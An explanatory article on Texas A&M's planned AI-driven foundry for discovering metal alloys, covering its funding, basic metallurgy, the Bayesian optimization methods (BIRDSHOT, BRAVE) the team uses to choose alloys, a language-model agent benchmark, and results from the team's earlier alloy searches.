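# The Aggie AI Foundry, a planned automated laboratory for new metal alloys

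## What was announced, and what a reader needs to know about alloys

The Aggie AI Foundry is a laboratory that Texas A&M University plans to build on its campus in College Station, Texas. ("Aggies" are the university's students and graduates.) It is meant to discover new alloys, which are metals that contain more than one chemical element. Software would propose each alloy, and robots would mix the ingredients, melt them together and test the resulting metal. The university announced the project and a $2 million grant from the WoodNext Foundation on 26 October 2026, in Texas A&M Stories' *Texas A&M to create AI-powered foundry for faster alloy discovery* (2026). Nobody has reported an alloy or a measurement from the foundry so far, and almost all public information about it comes from that release.

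### The donors and the two metallurgists

WoodNext manages the giving of Anthony and Susan Wood, who graduated from Texas A&M in 1987 and 1989. Anthony Wood founded the video-streaming company Roku and still runs it. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Roku Founder Anthony Wood Is a Billionaire Donor to Watch* (2023), WoodNext is the public name for the couple's philanthropy and doesn't appear to be a foundation in the usual sense. The money is held in donor-advised funds.

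The US tax agency, the IRS, defines a donor-advised fund as an account inside a charity. Once the donor pays money in, the charity legally controls it, but the donor can still advise on where it goes. The account funding the foundry is the WoodNext TAMU Fund. Texas A&M Engineering's *Forging the future* (2025) identified the charity as the Greater Houston Community Foundation when the same fund paid for something else. Strictly speaking, the Houston charity therefore makes the grant, on the Woods' advice. Inside Philanthropy found this kind of giving hard to follow from outside, and the university has announced the amount for the foundry but no schedule of payments.

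The Crucible is a 2,500-square-foot workshop where the department's undergraduates can melt, cast and forge metal. It is easy to confuse with the Aggie AI Foundry because one of the department's professors called it "a modern foundry of sorts", but the two are separate projects.

Ibrahim Karaman, who heads the Department of Materials Science and Engineering, and Raymundo Arróyave, its associate head for research, lead the foundry. They have published more than 100 papers together, with Karaman broadly responsible for making the metal and Arróyave for the computation. In *From decades to days* (2019), the Texas A&M Engineering Experiment Station (TEES) described an earlier project in which they divided the work the same way. Arróyave was already talking then about an autonomous platform for discovering materials. In an application for internal funds that Texas A&M (2023) posted, he named the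 idea the Autonomous Robotic Materials Scientist and added an AI "brain".

Later that year, Karaman, Arroyave and colleagues (2023) made a more concrete proposal. *High-Throughput Automated Materials Discovery Platform at TAMU* requested $1.45 million from the university towards a "Dust-To-Product Alloy Foundry" with four main pieces of equipment: a 3D printer that builds solid metal from several materials, a machine that heats and deforms metal automatically, a station that prepares samples, and an automatic tester for mechanical properties. The university does not mention this proposal in its 2026 release, so the planned facility may not have the same equipment. Still, if four core machines in an existing building cost about $1.45 million in 2023, $2 million in 2026 probably won't buy much more. In the caption to a stock photo in the release, the university writes that the grant "will help"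 its researchers build the facility. There may therefore be other funding, though the university names no other source.

### The plan, and the reasons for it

The release gives few engineering details. The researchers will train an AI system on physical models, algorithms and what metallurgists have learned from years of trial and error. The system will then propose alloys, and computer-controlled arms along an assembly line will mix, melt and test them. The university describes the store of ingredients as a three-dimensional periodic table, a wall cabinet of elements that the software controls.

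Much of Arróyave's case for the machines concerns students, whom Arróyave compares to line cooks in a big restaurant who want to be chefs but spend their days chopping onions. In four years the team designed, made and measured more than 1,150 alloys, and graduate students and postdoctoral researchers prepared every one by hand, at a rate of five or six a week. The count comes from Texas A&M Engineering's *Texas A&M to build first national self-driving laboratory for metals* (2026), an article on ARM-MIP, a $24.9 million national facility that the same two people will lead. In the same article, Mrinalini Mulukutla, a graduate student who helps coordinate the searches, complained about the manual coordination, sample tracking and data management that go on behind the AI.

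There are also many alloys that nobody has made. The university estimates that several dozen elements could be mixed in roughly a trillion ways. It doesn't show its calculation, but one way to get a similar figure is to count the alloys that contain five of 36 elements, with the share of each varying in steps of one atomic percent (at.%), a percentage of the alloy's atoms rather than its weight. There are 376,992 ways to choose the five elements and 3,764,376 ways to divide 100 percent among them with at least one percent each, which gives about 1.4 trillion alloys.

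At the students' rate, making them all would take around five billion years. A laboratory a thousand times faster would still need five million years, so most of the gain has to come from choosing well which alloys to make. Even one-percent steps may be too coarse. Texas A&M Engineering has warned that 0.1% more of a single element can totally change how a metal behaves. That is fair for some additions, such as carbon in iron, but probably an exaggeration for most swaps of one metal for another.

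A computer cannot replace the testing, because no program can reliably work out the strength of a finished piece from the alloy's recipe. Strength depends on much more than the recipe. Arróyave goes further, saying "there's no computational tool anywhere in the world" able to predict how an alloy will behave. Taken literally, this is too strong, since programs predict some properties, such as density, quite well. They are also getting easier to run, and AZoM's *Conversational AI Agent Automates Computational Simulations for Multi-Metal Alloy Discovery* (2026) describes a recent example.

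The university expects automation to cut the time it takes to develop an alloy from months to a week or less. It also expects the foundry to be the first laboratory of its kind in academia because, it says, similar automated laboratories work with materials that are easier to make and can't handle new metal alloys at temperatures up to 3,000 °C.

The university gives no opening date or building for the foundry. It does not list the furnaces, robots or test machines, or say how many alloys a month the foundry should produce, which properties it will measure, or what result would count as success. It did publish monthly targets for ARM-MIP in August 2026. No one outside the university has supplied the missing details about the foundry. The Eagle, the local newspaper, ran the same text under the university's byline as *Texas A&M to create AI-powered foundry for faster alloy discovery* (2026),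 and no later news of the foundry had turned up by early December 2026.

### What a furnace does to steel

People have long made alloys such as bronze, which is copper with a little tin, and steel, which is iron with a little carbon. Steel is the more instructive example because the same bar can turn out soft or hard depending on how it cools.

Pure iron is soft. Its atoms form a crystal, a regular, repeating pattern, and when a force pulls hard enough on the metal, layers of atoms slide past one another and the piece bends. The layers slip gradually, as a line of misplaced atoms called a dislocation moves through the crystal, much as a ruck moves across a carpet. Carbon atoms are far smaller than iron atoms and fit into the gaps between them, where they distort the pattern and hinder the dislocations, so a little carbon makes iron stronger. A steel for rails or hand tools might contain 0.8%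 carbon by weight, which is about 3.6% of its atoms (3.6 at.%), because carbon atoms are much lighter than iron atoms.

Iron atoms form one pattern at room temperature and a different one above 912 °C. The high-temperature pattern can hold up to about 2% carbon by weight, and the room-temperature pattern can hold almost none. A phase is a region of a solid with one crystal structure and near-uniform composition, and an alloy may contain one phase or several. At 800 °C the 0.8% steel is a single phase with all its carbon in solution. If it cools slowly, the iron can no longer hold the carbon, which moves out and collects in thin plates of a second phase, iron carbide, with nearly pure iron between the plates. The resulting steel is reasonably strong but still bends before it breaks.

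If a smith heats the same bar again and drops it into cold water, the carbon has no time to move. The iron still changes its pattern, but the carbon trapped inside strains the crystal. The result, called martensite, is brittle and three or four times as hard as the slowly cooled bar. To make a usable blade, the smith then warms it gently, which lets some of the carbon out of the crystal and makes the metal tougher but a little less hard. Texas A&M Engineering points to the blacksmith's quench because the two bars behave differently even though their chemistry is identical.

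The two bars differ only in their microstructure, the arrangement of grains, phases and defects inside the metal. Grains are the individual crystals that make up almost any piece of metal, and they are often a few hundredths of a millimetre across. Dislocations do not move easily from one grain to the next, so finer grains usually make a metal stronger. Forging and rolling also change the microstructure. Hammering cold metal fills it with dislocations that block one another, which makes the metal harder but less ductile, meaning that it stretches less before it breaks. Heating it strongly afterwards lets new, softer grains grow.

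Changing temperatures transform metals in many more ways than they do semiconductors or polymers, according to Sugiyama's *Application of In Situ Heating SEM Observation for Characterization of Metal Microstructure*: new particles precipitate, one phase turns into another, and elements migrate between phases. Arróyave therefore has a point about computers, because to predict an alloy's strength from its recipe, a program would have to connect atoms to grains some hundred thousand times larger, through every minute of heating and cooling. The alternative is measurement. For heat-resistant alloys, researchers need large datasets that link processing, structure and properties, and these typically take years of continuous experiments to build, according to *Automated High-Throughput System Developed to Generate Structural Materials Databases* (2025), from Japan's National Institute for Materials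 Science (NIMS).

In its press release, the university describes robots that mix, melt and test metals, but mentions no heat-treatment furnace, rolling mill or press. The design may well include them, since the release is short and the 2023 equipment list did include a machine to heat and deform metal. Without such equipment, the foundry could compare alloys only as they come out of the melt, and an alloy that looks poor at that stage can be good after proper treatment.

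### Alloys with several main metals

Steel and bronze each have one base metal and small additions. A high-entropy alloy has several main elements in comparable amounts. The best-known example, the Cantor alloy, contains chromium, manganese, iron, cobalt and nickel at 20 at.% each. The name comes from thermodynamics. For a completely random mixture, the entropy of mixing per mole of atoms is

S = −R Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ

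where xᵢ is the fraction of the atoms that belong to element i, and R is the gas constant. A bronze with 5 at.% tin comes to 0.20R. Five elements in equal parts come to 1.61R, eight times as much.

High entropy favours a random mixture over separation into distinct compounds, and the effect grows with temperature. It often fails to produce the simple single-phase alloys that metallurgists at first hoped to get easily, because some pairs of elements attract each other strongly enough to outweigh the entropy and form other phases. One of these, the sigma phase, is hard and so brittle that it can make an alloy unusable. Researchers therefore have to check each candidate. The Texas group spent a year with the Army Research Laboratory, the University of California, San Diego, and Georgia Tech developing a faster and more accurate way to find high-entropy alloys, according to Texas A&M Engineering's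 *Texas A&M selected for High-Throughput Materials Discovery for Extreme Environments Center*.

Refractory alloys are based on metals with very high melting points. Tungsten melts at 3,422 °C, tantalum at 3,017 °C, molybdenum at 2,623 °C and niobium at 2,477 °C, compared with 1,538 °C for iron. An alloy can be both refractory and high-entropy, such as one made of equal parts tungsten, tantalum, molybdenum and niobium. Engineers want such alloys for parts that run too hot for nickel, but many of the alloys are brittle at room temperature or oxidise quickly in hot air.

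The university's figure of 3,000 °C presumably refers to this family. It is probably the temperature for melting the alloys, although the university's wording suggests that the foundry would test them at up to that temperature. At 3,000 °C, molybdenum and niobium are liquid and tantalum is very nearly so, which means few of these alloys would be solid enough for a tensile test.

### The cycle of a self-driving laboratory

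In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment, machines carry it out, and the results guide the next choice. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds ARM-MIP, describes this cycle in its award summary as designing, making, testing and learning from new alloys. According to the NSF, an alloy can take more than a decade to go from concept to deployment, and the cycle covers the early part of that process.

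In one round for metals, the software might start with measurements of 40 alloys and pick eight more to try. Machines weigh out the elements for each, melt them, let the metal solidify, and perhaps heat or roll it. They then cut and polish a piece, measure its hardness or pull it until it breaks, and send the results to the software. The software now has data on 48 alloys, which it uses to revise its predictions and pick the next eight. A series of such rounds towards a stated goal is called a campaign.

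In a self-driving laboratory, robots run the experiments and software chooses them, whereas in a merely automated one people do the choosing. So far, software has suggested the Texas team's alloys and students have made them. The foundry's robots would take over the students' work.

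## How software chooses which alloys to make

Texas A&M has not published the foundry's software or said whether any of it exists yet. The most likely starting point is BIRDSHOT, the method that Karaman, Arróyave and their colleagues already use to decide which alloys to make. The name is short for "Batch-wise Improvement in Reduced Design Space using a Holistic Optimization Technique". The researchers first use physical calculations to rule out most of the possible alloys, then use a statistical model to pick a few at a time from the rest.

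*Accelerated Multi-Objective Alloy Discovery through Efficient Bayesian Methods* (Hastings, Mulukutla and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and a search that used it. *A BRAVE Alloy Design Campaign (Bayesian Risk-aware Alloy discovery and Exploration)* (Mulukutla, Khatamsaz and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to weigh the risk that an alloy will give no usable data. Both searches concerned alloys of metals such as nickel, cobalt and iron, which melt at roughly 1,400 °C. The team could rank refractory alloys in the same way, but it would need different filters and new measurements.

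### Counting the possible alloys

The 2024 search used six metals: aluminium, vanadium, chromium, iron, cobalt and nickel. The share of each could vary in steps of 5 at.%. Choosing a mixture is then like dealing out 20 tokens, each worth 5 at.%, among six metals. Lay the tokens in a row and put five dividers among them. The tokens before the first divider are aluminium, those between the first and second are vanadium, and so on. The row has 25 places, and every choice of five places for the dividers gives a different mixture, so the number of mixtures is

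C(25,5) = 25! / (5! × 20!) = 53,130

Six of these are pure metals, which leaves 53,124 alloys. At five or six alloys a week, the students would need nearly two centuries to make them all.

In general, n elements in d steps give C(n + d − 1, n − 1) mixtures. The BRAVE search added manganese and copper and used steps of 4 at.%, which gives 3,365,848 alloys. With the same eight metals, steps of 2 at.% give 264 million alloys and steps of 1 at.% give 26 billion. The count reaches the university's figure of a trillion only if the choice of metals also varies, as in the earlier estimate for five-element alloys drawn from 36 elements.

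The 5 at.% step size is a compromise. The team's furnace usually comes within 1 at.% of the intended recipe, so the grid skips many alloys that the team could make and tell apart, and it could miss a good alloy with a narrow composition range. But a finer grid takes more computing time, and neighbouring alloys on it often have nearly the same properties.

### Ruling out alloys by calculation

CALPHAD, short for "calculation of phase diagrams", is a method for computing which phases an alloy should form at a given temperature. It relies on the Gibbs energy, a quantity that reaches its minimum when a material at constant temperature and pressure has settled completely. For each possible phase, a database holds a formula of roughly this form:

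G = Σ xᵢGᵢ + RT Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ + G_excess

Here Gᵢ is the energy of pure element i in that phase's crystal structure, and T is the temperature in kelvin. The middle term is −T times the entropy of mixing from the earlier formula. The last term covers the attraction and repulsion between different elements, and researchers fit it to measurements, mostly on alloys of two or three elements. A program then searches for the combination of phases with the lowest total energy. The Texas team uses Thermo-Calc for this. The result might be a single phase for one alloy, and 92% of that phase and 8% sigma for a neighbouring composition.

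For alloys with six or eight elements, the program has to extrapolate from simpler ones. It also computes the state an alloy would reach given unlimited time, but real metal may cool too fast to reach it. The team's experiments later showed that some of the program's predictions were wrong.

Hastings and colleagues kept only the alloys that met four conditions. One was that, above 700 °C, the alloy had to be almost entirely face-centred cubic (FCC), a crystal structure in which atoms sit at the corners of a cube and in the middle of each face. Metals with this structure, such as nickel and copper, are usually ductile. The team wanted a single phase because single-phase alloys are easier to process and more predictable in use.

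An alloy also had to freeze over a range of no more than 100 °C. Most alloys solidify gradually as they cool, and when the range is wide, the last parts to freeze differ in composition from the first and the casting is more likely to have defects. The third condition was a thermal conductivity above 5 W/(m·K), so that parts could shed heat. This threshold is low, since even stainless steel, a poor conductor for a metal, is at about 15. The density had to be below 8.5 g/cm³. Nickel and cobalt are both at about 8.9, so an alloy made almost entirely of those two would fail.

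Only 2,437 of the 53,124 alloys passed, or about 4.6%. Hastings and colleagues do not give a count for each condition, but the crystal structure condition probably removed the most. Apart from upper limits on each metal, it was the only condition in the BRAVE search, where it cut 1,490,129 alloys to 27,074. Every alloy that survived contained nickel.

These calculations take little time compared with experiments. In the BRAVE search, one processor core handled an average of about 44,000 alloys a day, so the whole list would take 34 days on a single core, or about eight hours on a hundred.

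There are quicker rules of thumb, but Hastings and colleagues found them inadequate. One of them compares the sizes of the atoms and sets the entropy of mixing against the heat of mixing. It would have passed more than 15,000 of the 53,124 alloys as single-phase at 700 °C. Another rule accepts an alloy only if the entropy term outweighs the strongest attraction between any two of its elements. For aluminium and nickel that attraction is 677 meV per atom (a meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt). With six metals in equal parts, the entropy term is kT ln 6, where k is 0.0862 meV per kelvin, so the alloy would need a temperature of

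T = 677 / (0.0862 × 1.79) ≈ 4,390 K

That is about 4,100 °C, hot enough to boil all six metals. The rule is far too strict, because the team has made solid single-phase alloys that break it.

Any filter of this kind can reject a good alloy without anyone noticing, because nobody makes the alloys it rejects. If it passes a bad alloy, the experiment reveals the mistake.

### Picking a varied first batch

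Before choosing any alloys, Hastings and colleagues split the 2,437 candidates into two groups by predicted stacking fault energy, with 1,550 below 50 mJ/m² and 887 above. In an FCC crystal, layers of atoms stack in a repeating order, and a stacking fault is a place where a layer is out of order. When these faults take little energy to create, the metal tends to deform by forming mirror-image regions called twins, which help it harden as it stretches. The team suspected that alloys with low and high fault energies would behave differently, so it searched each group separately.

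A statistical model trained on several hundred quantum-mechanical calculations predicted the fault energies. Its typical error was 22.6 mJ/m², nearly half the cutoff value, so a fair number of alloys are probably in the wrong group.

Without measurements, the best first batch is a varied one. Hastings and colleagues used a procedure called k-medoids, which picks k alloys from the list to minimize the total difference in composition between the candidates and their nearest picks. Picking from the list matters because an average of several candidates' compositions might not be on the grid, or might fail the filter. They picked eight alloys from each group this way.

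K-medoids still picks more alloys from crowded parts of the list. Mulukutla and colleagues noticed that combinations of metals with many surviving alloys would take up most of the places, so they first picked 1,000 representatives from 26,621 candidates and then divided the 16 places by quota among the combinations. Finally, they adjusted the selection to spread the 16 alloys as far apart as possible.

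### Predicting the properties of untested alloys

Once the first measurements are in, the software needs a prediction for every other alloy, along with an estimate of how far off it may be. BIRDSHOT gets both from a Gaussian process. The model assumes that alloys with similar compositions have similar properties, and it expresses the similarity of two alloys x and x′ as a covariance:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−Σ (xₕ − x′ₕ)² / 2lₕ²)

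The sum runs over the elements, and s is the uncertainty about an alloy unlike any tested so far. Each lₕ is a length scale, which sets how far one can change the amount of element h before a measurement stops being informative. For an untested alloy x, the predicted value μ and the variance σ² are

μ(x) = kᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k

Here y is the list of measurements, k holds the covariances between x and each tested alloy, and K holds those among the tested alloys. The σₙ² term allows for measurement error, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of past measurements, and the inverse matrix reduces the weight of tests that largely repeat one another. The second formula does not contain y, so with the other settings fixed, the uncertainty depends only on which alloys the team has tested, not on the results.

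Suppose the team expects any alloy to have a hardness of 2.5 ± 0.5 GPa, then measures one at 3.1 GPa. With a length scale of 20 at.% for every element and no measurement error, the exponential is 0.78 for a second alloy that has 10 at.% more vanadium and 10 at.% less nickel. The predicted hardness of the second alloy is 2.5 + 0.78 × 0.6, or about 2.97 GPa, and the uncertainty shrinks from 0.5 to 0.31 GPa. For a swap of 40 at.%, the exponential is only 0.02, and the prediction returns to about 2.5 ± 0.5 GPa.

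The formulas as written assume a baseline of zero, but one can add any other starting guess, such as the 2.5 GPa here. Hastings and colleagues kept the baseline at zero and set s to 0.6 times the best value found so far. This puts two standard deviations above zero at 1.2 times the record, because they assumed that a 20% improvement was achievable. With these settings, a completely unfamiliar alloy has about a 5% chance in the model of beating the record on any one property.

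For the BRAVE search, the team replaced the flat baseline with estimates from a theory by Varvenne, Luque and Curtin, which predicts the strength of an FCC alloy from how badly its atoms fit together. The Gaussian process then only has to learn the difference between theory and experiment, and its predictions fall back on the theory far from any tested alloy. This should help most in the early rounds, when there are few measurements, provided that the theory is roughly right for these alloys.

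Both searches used a separate Gaussian process for each property, which wastes some information. Stronger metals tend to be less ductile, for instance, so a strength test also gives some information about ductility. The BIRDSHOT Center's *Publications* page lists a 2023 paper by Khatamsaz, Vela and Arróyave that proposes a single joint model for this reason. Alvi, Janssen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Hierarchical Gaussian process-based Bayesian optimization for materials discovery in high entropy alloy* that joint models solved design problems on which separate ones failed. Arróyave also co-wrote that paper. A joint model also lets a quick measurement partly replace a slow one, which would be useful in a laboratory where some tests take minutes and others take days.

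### Scoring an alloy on several properties

Bayesian optimization chooses the next experiments using a score that rewards both good predicted properties and high uncertainty. A score based only on the predictions would keep selecting close relatives of the best alloy so far, while one based only on uncertainty would select unfamiliar alloys regardless of their predicted properties.

With one property, the score can be the expected improvement over the best value measured so far. With several, there is usually no single best alloy. Suppose two tested alloys have values of (2,4) and (4,2) on two properties where higher is better. Each beats the other on one property, so both belong to the Pareto set, the alloys for which no other tested alloy is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. An alloy at (2,3) would not belong, because (2,4) equals it on the first property and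 beats it on the second.

The hypervolume measures how good the whole set is. With two properties it is an area, measured from a fixed reference point, here (0,0). The alloys at (2,4) and (4,2) each cover a rectangle of area 8, but the rectangles overlap by 4, so together they cover 12. With three properties the hypervolume is an ordinary volume, and with five it is the five-dimensional equivalent.

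Now suppose there is time to make one more alloy. One candidate is certain to land at (3,3), which would raise the area from 12 to 13, a gain of 1. Another has a 30% chance of landing at (4,4), which would raise the area to 16, and otherwise it adds nothing. Its expected gain is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so it has the higher score, even though it will probably fail.

This score is the expected hypervolume improvement, or EHVI. A Gaussian process gives a bell curve for each property and not a simple 30% chance, so the calculation becomes an integral. For properties that one wants to maximise, it is

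EHVI(x) = ∫ Πᵢ Φ((μᵢ(x) − zᵢ) / σᵢ(x)) dz

The integral runs over all points z, above the reference point, that the tested alloys do not yet cover. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the product is the probability that the new alloy will equal or beat z on every property. In the example, the uncovered part of the square up to (4,4) has an area of 4, and the new alloy has a 30% chance of covering each point in it, so the integral is again 1.2.

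The reference point affects the result. An alloy at (5,1) would add 1 to the area measured from (0,0) but nothing if the reference point were (1,1). A reference point far below the data therefore makes alloys that are very good on one property and poor on another look more valuable. Units matter less, because rescaling one property multiplies every volume by the same factor and in principle leaves the ranking unchanged. This applies to the scaling used by Hastings and colleagues, who multiplied strain-rate sensitivity by 100 to balance its influence.

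### Choosing a batch

EHVI picks one best alloy, but the furnace and test machines can handle a batch. The second-ranked alloy is often almost identical to the first, so making the eight top-scoring alloys would waste most of the batch.

The second difficulty is that nobody knows the right length scales at the start. With only eight or sixteen measurements, fitting them can easily give bad values, which then lead to confident predictions. BIRDSHOT deals with both problems by using many models at once. The software draws 1,000 sets of length scales, each between 5 and 95 at.%, and builds a Gaussian process for every property from each set. It then finds the alloy with the highest EHVI under each of the 1,000 resulting models. Many of the models give the same alloy, and k-medoids reduces the 1,000 suggestions to eight. Alloys suggested more often have more influence on the selection, so the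 batch leans towards alloys that look good under many different length scales.

Hastings and colleagues also ran the search on a computer, with 1,000 alloys whose properties they had already calculated. The goal was to find the 21 alloys with the best combinations of high density and high entropy of mixing. The software began with 20 varied alloys and added 20 per round. Within 80 tests, it had found more than half of the 21. Picking at random would take about 500 tests to get that far.

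This problem was easy because density and entropy both change smoothly with composition. Density is close to an average over the elements, and entropy can be calculated from the recipe with a formula. Ductility, by contrast, can drop sharply when a brittle phase appears. Random picking is also a weak baseline, as the paper concedes, because no metallurgist works that way. The simulation does show that the procedure works when its assumption of smoothness holds.

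A further simulation compared testing alloys in batches of 20 with testing them one at a time, assuming six weeks for a batch and two weeks for a single alloy. Working one at a time lets the model learn from each result before the next choice, but it produces only three alloys in the time of a batch. The batches improved the Pareto set faster, and their results varied less from run to run. If robots could make and test an alloy in a few hours, there would be much less reason to wait for a full batch.

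### Allowing for alloys that fail

The plain EHVI score assumes that every alloy will give usable measurements. Some don't, because they form the sigma phase or crack during rolling. Measurements of a weak alloy still improve the model by showing where not to look, but an alloy that breaks before testing provides no strength measurement.

Return to the risky candidate with an expected gain of 1.2. If there is only a 50% chance that it will give usable data, its expected gain falls to 0.6, and the certain gain of 1 becomes the better choice. BRAVE's formula has the same form:

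score(x) = EHVI(x) × P(x)

P is the estimated probability that the alloy will be feasible, meaning that it will form a single FCC phase. The estimate comes from a Gaussian process classifier, a version of the same model that outputs a probability. The classifier is trained on X-ray measurements of the phases in each finished alloy, so even failed alloys provide useful training data.

Mulukutla and colleagues applied P more narrowly than the formula suggests. They set P to 1 for every alloy that CALPHAD had passed. They returned a rejected alloy to the list only if the classifier gave it a probability of at least 0.8, and then multiplied its score by that probability.

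On this description, the penalty is at most 20% and never applies to an alloy that passed the CALPHAD check. The risky candidate in the example would either keep its full 1.2 or be left off the list. The rule would mainly restore some wrongly rejected alloys, which is worthwhile because such mistakes easily stay hidden, but it would do little to steer the team away from alloys that wrongly passed. Elsewhere the paper describes the penalty as if it applied to all risky candidates, so the code may do more than the stated rule. In either case, the classifier predicts only phases, not cracking during rolling.

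The threshold of 0.8 is a rule of thumb. The team took alloys that had passed the CALPHAD check, shifted their compositions by 2 at.% in various directions and ran the calculation again. Of 1,154,207 shifted alloys, 78.3% were still predicted to be FCC, and the team took a probability near 0.8 to mean that an alloy could tolerate small changes. The 78.3% only compares CALPHAD predictions with each other, so it does not show that 80% of the alloys to which the classifier gives 0.8 are actually FCC.

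### Why the best alloys are often near the edge

Staying well inside the region where the FCC phase is stable would be a simpler way to avoid failures, but it could exclude the best alloys. Vanadium strengthens these alloys, but too much of it produces the sigma phase. For example, if each extra atomic percent of vanadium added 10 MPa of strength and sigma appeared above 22 at.%, the strongest permitted alloy would contain 22 at.% vanadium. An alloy kept 4 at.% below that limit for safety would be 40 MPa weaker.

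The general statement is a result from optimization theory, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Suppose that one wants the highest value of f(x), such as strength, among alloys for which g(x) ≤ 0, where g is positive if the alloy forms sigma. If the limit is what stops further improvement, then at the best permitted point

∇f = λ∇g, with λ > 0 and g(x) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase. The equation means that the changes that raise strength fastest also lead most directly into the sigma region, and g(x) = 0 means that the alloy lies on the boundary. If strength peaked inside the safe region, λ would be zero and the boundary would not matter. The argument therefore holds only where the element that improves the property also destabilises the phase. Strictly, it also applies only to one property and a continuous range of compositions, while BRAVE had five properties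 and a grid, as Mulukutla and colleagues acknowledge.

The researchers report that their three strongest alloys were near the edge of phase stability, since all three contained 24 at.% vanadium, as did three alloys that formed sigma. However, 24 at.% was also the most vanadium the search allowed, so it is less clear how close the alloys were to the edge of phase stability.

The team tested risk weighting separately in a computer benchmark with 23,694 alloys of the original six metals. The benchmark used an older CALPHAD database as the imperfect filter and a newer one as the truth. Each run allowed 210 tests. The two tasks both combined calculated strength with a rough indicator of ductility.

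| How the software chose | Final hypervolume in the two tasks | Tests spent on infeasible alloys |
|---|---|---|
| EHVI alone | Near zero | Over 90% |
| EHVI, only among alloys that the older database passed | 7.25 and 4.66 | About 15% |
| EHVI multiplied by a risk weight | 7.25 and 4.66 | About 15–20% |
| EHVI multiplied by the true answer (1 or 0) | 7.25 and 4.66 | About 170–190 tests |

Ignoring feasibility clearly did badly. But the simple filter ended with the same hypervolume as risk weighting and wasted no more tests, so the benchmark gives little reason to prefer the more elaborate method. Mulukutla and colleagues emphasise that the filter levelled off early and that risk weighting matched the version with perfect knowledge. That match is less impressive because they computed the risk weight from the newer database, which also supplied the true answers and would not be available in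 a real search. The last row is also odd, since multiplying an infeasible alloy's score by zero should have kept it out of the batch. The better evidence for BRAVE, though weak, comes from the metal that the team made.

Something like BRAVE would probably be useful for refractory alloys, where the limits are harder to calculate. The BIRDSHOT Center also lists a 2023 study of alloys of molybdenum, niobium, titanium, vanadium and tungsten for gas turbine blades. The alloys had to be ductile at room temperature and strong when hot, among other requirements. The software learned some of the limits during the search instead of receiving them all at the start, and it identified 21 Pareto-optimal alloys that met all the limits. This study is closer to the foundry's stated purpose than either FCC search.

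### Language models that propose alloys

The university wants its AI system to learn from metallurgists' experience as well as from physics. It could use a large language model for this, because these models are trained on much of what metallurgists have written, but it has not said that it will. An agent built on a large language model can suggest an alloy, call other programs to check it and revise the suggestion based on the result.

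*From Phase Prediction to Phase Design* (Peivaste and Belouettar, 2026) describes a test of an agent of this kind at the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology. The agent used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model that newer ones have since overtaken. It searched for high-entropy alloys with a given crystal structure: FCC, body-centred cubic (BCC, with an atom in the middle of the cube instead of on its faces) or a mixture of the two. One of its three tools checked that a recipe was valid, another predicted the alloy's phase, and the third ran Bayesian optimization to suggest an alloy if the agent got stuck. The phase predictor learned from published experiments and was right for 94.66% of the alloys that the researchers held back to test it.

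The instructions included typical compositions for each structure, and each run began with a hint, such as starting from nickel, cobalt, chromium and iron. The researchers then counted how many of the agent's ten best proposals closely resembled held-back real alloys. On average, 38% did for FCC, 18% for BCC and 38% for the mixture. Bayesian optimization and random search both scored almost zero, although they called the phase predictor more times.

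This doesn't show that language models are better at designing alloys. Bayesian optimization was set up to find recipes with a high predicted probability of the right structure, and it did that about as well as the agent or better. For BCC, its best recipes averaged 100% and the agent's 95%. It wasn't set up to stay close to published alloys, which is what the score rewarded. But staying near known alloys has some value, because a phase predictor is least reliable for recipes unlike anything in its training data.

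In a further experiment in the same paper, Peivaste and Belouettar removed the metallurgical guidance from the agent's instructions, and its score rose for all three structures. For BCC it rose from 12% to 69% in matched runs. Without the guidance, the agent mostly proposed well-known alloys. Among its FCC proposals that the predictor rated above 80%, about 85% were the Cantor alloy or close relatives of it. An agent can therefore score well on this test by recalling alloys from the literature, which is of little use to a laboratory that wants new ones. With the guidance, the agent's proposals were more varied, but nobody knows whether they were any good.

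The agent also worked only on crystal structure and did not predict strength, ductility or resistance to heat. Peivaste and Belouettar did not make any of the alloys it proposed.

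## What the Texas team's earlier alloy searches found

Karaman, Arróyave and their colleagues have published three searches in which they made and tested alloys that the software chose. The searches cover 176 of the more than 1,150 alloys the team has made. Two date from 2024. The third, BRAVE, dates from June 2026 and is the best guide to what the method can do now. The US Army Research Laboratory sponsored the first search and BRAVE, which probably explains why several of the target properties concern impacts.

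### Eighty alloys of six metals

In the first search, Hastings and colleagues looked for alloys of aluminium, vanadium, chromium, iron, cobalt and nickel that did well on three properties. The first was hardness, which they measured by nanoindentation, pressing a tiny diamond tip into the metal. The second was the ratio of tensile strength to yield strength. Yield strength is the stress at which a metal starts to deform permanently, and tensile strength is the highest stress it reaches before it starts to fail, so a high ratio means the metal hardens a lot as it deforms. The third was strain-rate sensitivity, which is how much harder a metal becomes when it is deformed faster.

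The team reports tensile strength as true stress, which is the force divided by the cross-section of the sample after stretching has thinned it. Handbooks usually divide by the original cross-section, so their figures are lower.

The team searched the groups with low and high predicted stacking fault energy in parallel. In each search, they made eight alloys a round for five rounds, for a total of 80 across both searches. The table compares the best value in the first round with the best after all five, excluding alloys that didn't meet the team's requirements.

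| Property | Low fault energy, first round → all rounds | High fault energy, first round → all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tensile/yield strength ratio | 1.68 → 2.93 | 2.13 → 2.64 |
| Hardness (GPa) | 2.90 → 3.82 | 3.40 → 3.48 |
| Strain-rate sensitivity | 0.0088 → 0.0089 | 0.0086 → 0.0087 |

Across all valid alloys, the strength ratio ranged from 1.38 to 2.93 and hardness from 1.63 to 3.82 GPa. The highest values of both came from alloys with 25 at.% vanadium and 40 or 50 at.% cobalt. Strain-rate sensitivity hardly changed, and there was probably little improvement to find. At a sensitivity of 0.009, deforming a metal ten times faster makes it only about 2% harder, which is typical of FCC metals.

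The hypervolume rose in every round of both searches. Hastings and colleagues plot it relative to the first round and give no figures in the text. The rise is weak evidence that the optimisation worked, though they consider such a steady rise unlikely without it. Adding alloys can never lower the hypervolume, and a random search would usually raise it too while there are few alloys to beat. Mulukutla and colleagues acknowledge this in the BRAVE paper.

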